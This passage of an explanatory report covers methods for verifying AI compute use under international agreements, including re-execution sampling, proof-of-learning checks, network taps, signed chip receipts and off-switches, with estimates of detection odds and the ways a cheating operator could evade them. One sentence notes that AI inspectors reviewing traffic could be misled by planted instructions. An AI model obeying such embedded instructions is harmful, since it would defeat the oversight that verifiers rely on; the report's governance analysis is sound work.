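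Alternatively, the verifier can look for a job's physical pattern. It runs the declared job on similar hardware that it trusts and records how power use and network traffic change over time. It then counts only the data centre's chip-hours that show the same pattern. This could reveal that a prover had made its program faster than the verifier assumed, if the change also altered the pattern. The method assumes that nobody can do the job in fewer chip-hours while producing the same measurements, and researchers have yet to establish whether that is true.

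### Re-running a sample of the work

All these methods assume that the declared jobs took place. Re-execution tests this assumption. The prover keeps a record of inputs and outputs, and the verifier has a random sample of the work rerun. Baker and colleagues want to establish that each record is faithful, meaning that running the declared job gives the recorded result, and unique, meaning that nobody could in practice have produced the record without running the job.

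If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* of them at random, it finds at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. As with the list of chips, about 300 checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding one if 1 per cent of the records are false, and about 3,000 are needed if only 0.1 per cent are. These numbers do not depend on the total number of records, so a larger data centre does not need more checks. But the records should represent similar amounts of computation, since a few very large false ones could otherwise be missed. The verifier could also choose records with a probability proportional to the computation they claim.

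Two honest runs of the same model can give slightly different results, because rounding errors depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, re-execution prototypes leave about 1 per cent of a model's output unexplained.

Better records may remove this error. Naci Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, exactly reproduced the output of Qwen3 4B, a small language model, by simulating the order in which the original chip added its numbers. Cankaya proposes in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* that operators record the chip type, the model weights, the software versions, how they divided the work among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the last of these changes while the model is running. The simulation is still a demonstration, and nobody has optimised it for speed.

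The two sides also need a place to run the sample, because neither trusts the other's computers and the records may contain customers' data. Cankaya's overview describes an isolated room in the prover's data centre with at least three small clusters. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party supplies a third. All the clusters receive the same inputs, and a result leaves the room only if their outputs match. A small, simple device can also use a fast but untrusted chip. The device sends the chip the inputs but not the output the prover claimed, so the chip can't copy that output.

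Zero-knowledge proofs, which Pearl uses to keep its miners' matrices secret, could make the room unnecessary, but *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the computational overhead of existing proof systems as prohibitive. Cankaya's overview cites a system that took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove one forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (pieces of text). The forward pass would take the A100 about 0.2 seconds at peak speed, so the proof takes thousands of times as long.

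That is far too slow for proving every answer, but it may be fast enough for a sample. At that speed, 3,000 proofs would take about 670 GPU-hours, or less than seven hours on 100 GPUs. Proofs for larger models and longer texts would take longer. These proofs also use integers, while most models use floating-point numbers, so the outputs may not match exactly.

Even a correct result does not establish how much computation the prover used. The accounts also depend on the assumptions that the prover ran each job as many times as it declared, that the code contains no operations the prover could have skipped, and that no calculation using less compute predicts the same output. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for duplicate jobs and asking for intermediate results as well as final ones. They consider unnecessary operations the hardest of these problems, because the verifier has to understand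 the code to find them.

Re-execution and compute accounting therefore depend on each other. The verifier needs re-execution to confirm the jobs in the accounts, and good accounts limit how much computation the prover could have spent fabricating convincing records.

### Checking a training run

Repeating a whole training run would take as much compute as the original, so the verifier repeats only parts of it. During training, the prover saves copies of the model called checkpoints. The verifier chooses pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random, trains from the first on the declared data, and checks whether it arrives at the second. Jia and colleagues proposed this method in 2021 and called it proof of learning.

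Random checks would probably miss a record assembled from pieces of different runs, because only the joins would be wrong. Choi and colleagues therefore added tests of the whole run in 2023, in a scheme called proof of training data. The starting weights and data order must be verifiably random, so that the prover cannot have chosen them to suit a false record. Models also tend to memorize data they have just seen, so the verifier can check whether each checkpoint has memorized the data it was supposedly just trained on. Sudden jumps in the weights would be another warning sign.

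Baker and colleagues consider these tests powerful but note that researchers have done only limited experiments with them. Nobody has proved that the tests would catch every false record. The random ordering also fails when a model generates its own data during training, as in some reinforcement learning, because that data does not exist in advance. The verifier would then have to examine how the model generated the data.

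The compute needed to check a run depends on how often the prover saves a checkpoint. If a run of 10²⁵ operations has 10,000 equal stretches between checkpoints, repeating one takes 10²¹ operations, or about 700 chip-hours. Checking 300 of them would add 3 per cent to the run's compute. With 100,000 stretches, the same number of checks would add only 0.3 per cent, but the prover would need ten times the storage. For a model as large as DeepSeek-V3, with 10.7 terabytes per checkpoint, storage would rise from 107 petabytes to more than an exabyte.

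These checks can also provide evidence about the purpose of the training, because the verifier's software examines the data and the code. For example, it could search for data about weapons, or require the prover to show that a random sample of the data came from a known public collection. It could also check that the code has the usual structure of a training program. A capable AI model could do much of this review inside the isolated room, so that no person on the verifier's side would see the prover's secrets.

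Some jobs on AI chips, such as physics simulations, have nothing to do with AI. A verifier could check a simulation in much the same way, by repeating the calculation between two saved states. Another option is to move non-AI jobs to ordinary processors, so that the AI chips run only jobs that the verifier knows how to check.

### Records of network traffic

A verifier that re-runs jobs from the prover's own list learns nothing about a job missing from the list. The network taps of Cankaya and colleagues address this by recording a hash of everything that enters or leaves the data centre. The verifier can later pick some hashes and ask for the original traffic. If the prover cannot supply data that matches a hash, it fails the test. If no declared job explains the data, the verifier has reason to investigate.

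A chatbot service's traffic contains users' questions and the model's answers, so it is much better evidence of purpose than a count of operations. An auditor can check whether an approved model gave a particular answer and whether the agreement allows that use. Traffic between chips inside the cluster is less informative because it is mostly arrays of numbers.

For a service, the storage is manageable. Each token of an answer usually travels in a separate message, which adds about 200 bytes, so a data centre that produced a trillion tokens a day would have to keep at least 200 terabytes a day, or 18 petabytes over 90 days. Inside a cluster, a single server can send about 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds, so taps on those links would have to sample the traffic.

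This matters for training because the chips in a large run exchange updates over the fast internal links. Taps at the outer boundary would record the data going in and the trained model coming out, but would miss most of what happens in between. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus comparatively cheap parts. Cankaya's target for a complete system is less than 10 per cent of the cost of the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1 per cent, but no full-scale system exists yet to test this.

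When a re-run gives the wrong result, the verifier has to find out why. The prover may have run a different job, someone may have recorded the wrong software version, or a chip may have made an error. Cankaya's overview recommends testing the system to learn how often honest mismatches occur, and agreeing beforehand how to investigate mismatches. Otherwise a cheating prover could blame every mismatch on a malfunction, or the verifier could treat every malfunction as a violation and destroy the agreement.

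Some rules about permitted use are also harder to check than others. Software can determine definitively whether a model is on an approved list, but deciding whether a conversation is part of a fraud takes judgement. Cankaya suggests using AI inspectors for such cases, but the text they read might contain instructions designed to mislead them.

### Signed receipts from the chips

The estimates of utilisation would matter much less if each chip kept a trustworthy count of its own work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing every AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, called a guarantee processor. All data and instructions for the AI chip would pass through this processor, so it could record what the chip did and sign the record with a secret key. The enclosure would erase the key if someone tried to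 open it.

The guarantee processors could then add up their records without publishing them. Each would send its signed figure to the others in encrypted form, and together they would release only a statement such as "this model was trained with less than *X* total FLOP". The verifier would learn that the run was below the limit but not its size. The same system could show that no run above the limit had ever used a given group of chips.

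The prover must not be able to leave out a receipt. Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip keep a protected count of the receipts it has issued. The verifier would send a new random number with each request for the count, so that the prover could not reuse an old answer. If a chip had issued 500 receipts and the prover handed over 499, the verifier would know that one was missing. The verifier could also compare the chip-hours on the receipts with the hours the chip was running.

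Baker and colleagues think security features inside chips could eventually have the smallest margins of error of any method they examined. But receipts exist only for chips with the new hardware, and they are only as reliable as the enclosure and the companies that made it. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but say early versions may have to compromise on security.

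### How large a violation has to be

Baker's group and Cankaya disagree about whether totals are enough. Baker's group argues that accounting for a high enough fraction of the compute rules out large undeclared use of the prover's known data centres, where "large" means thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Five thousand of the example chips could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training in 90 days.

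The argument is sound, but it needs more accurate accounts than those in the table. The table's errors add up to 13.8 million chip-hours, enough to run about 6,400 chips for 90 days, which already counts as large by this definition. To rule out a hidden job on 1,000 chips, the verifier would have to reduce the total error below 1 per cent. Baker and colleagues also mention a threshold of hundreds of thousands of chips, which would be far easier to check. The draft treaty's ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP is much stricter than either, since about 320 chips could reach that limit in 90 days.

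Smaller uses could go undetected within the margin of error. Unexplained time in declared data centres could also supplement hidden chips, so a verifier that checked each against a separate limit might miss a violation that used both.

Cankaya expects even accurate totals to be inadequate. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* calls for evidence that identifies every forward pass, because future agreements may restrict what people do with a model as well as how much they train it. The hardest violation to detect would be the use of a permitted model for forbidden work. Suppose a fraudster uses a model with 100 billion parameters to process 10,000 tokens. This takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations, or five seconds on one chip at 40 per cent utilisation. Accounts for 100,000 chips could not reveal a gap that small.

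Even when every forward pass is identified, the verifier is unlikely to find such a case through random checks. If one record in a billion is forbidden, 3,000 random checks have only about a 1 in 330,000 chance of including it. Random checks limit the proportion of forbidden records, much as accounting limits the proportion of unexplained chip-hours. To find rare violations, the verifier would have to screen far more of the records automatically or know where to look. It can also search stored records again later with better software, which might deter a prover that cannot predict what that software will find.

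Cankaya's overview also leaves open what scale of evasion would matter, though it accepts violations too small to have consequences. It includes resource accounting as a defence against hidden jobs but leaves the method to work that others have yet to publish. Detailed records and totals seem useful for different rules. A limit on large training runs mainly needs good totals, whereas a ban on particular uses needs records of what the models did.

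### Switching chips off or running them jointly

For some agreements, both kinds of evidence may not be worth the effort. *Notes on Software-Based Compute-Usage Verification*, which describes the memory-exhaustion scheme, expresses doubt that software proofs have an advantage over simpler arrangements. Inspectors can tell whether a large data centre is off by checking its power use and cooling. For countries that want to keep using AI assistants, the note suggests putting the GPUs in a data centre in Greenland, where an American and a Chinese technician would jointly set up each GPU to run an agreed model.

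The verifier would then know what software each chip started with, without having to infer it from puzzles. The two countries would still need to guard the machines against later changes. The arrangement also works much better for a small number of fixed models than for models that companies constantly update.

The note is mainly concerned with secret training of more powerful models, and it assumes that even a very large amount of inference on an approved model, such as Llama 3.3 70B, is harmless. If so, the verifier can ignore how people use the approved model and only has to make sure that the chips do not do "very much" else. The note gives no figure for "very much". It acknowledges that the assumption could be wrong if the approved model is itself dangerous, or if its answers are good enough to train a much more capable one. Joint operation would then need limits on use as well, and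 the verifier would again have to check what the chips' work was for.

Future chips might be quicker to switch off, and it might be easier to check that they are off. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of small security circuits into each chip. Each circuit would separately check for a current authorisation and block essential operations without one, so disabling a single circuit would not unlock the chip. This would work only for new generations of chips, but inspectors can already disconnect existing ones.

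An operator that does not need a chip for several weeks can disconnect it and save the electricity that puzzles would use. Puzzles make more sense for a chip that is idle at night and needed to serve users in the morning, because the operator can stop a puzzle within seconds but would need an inspector to unseal a disconnected rack.
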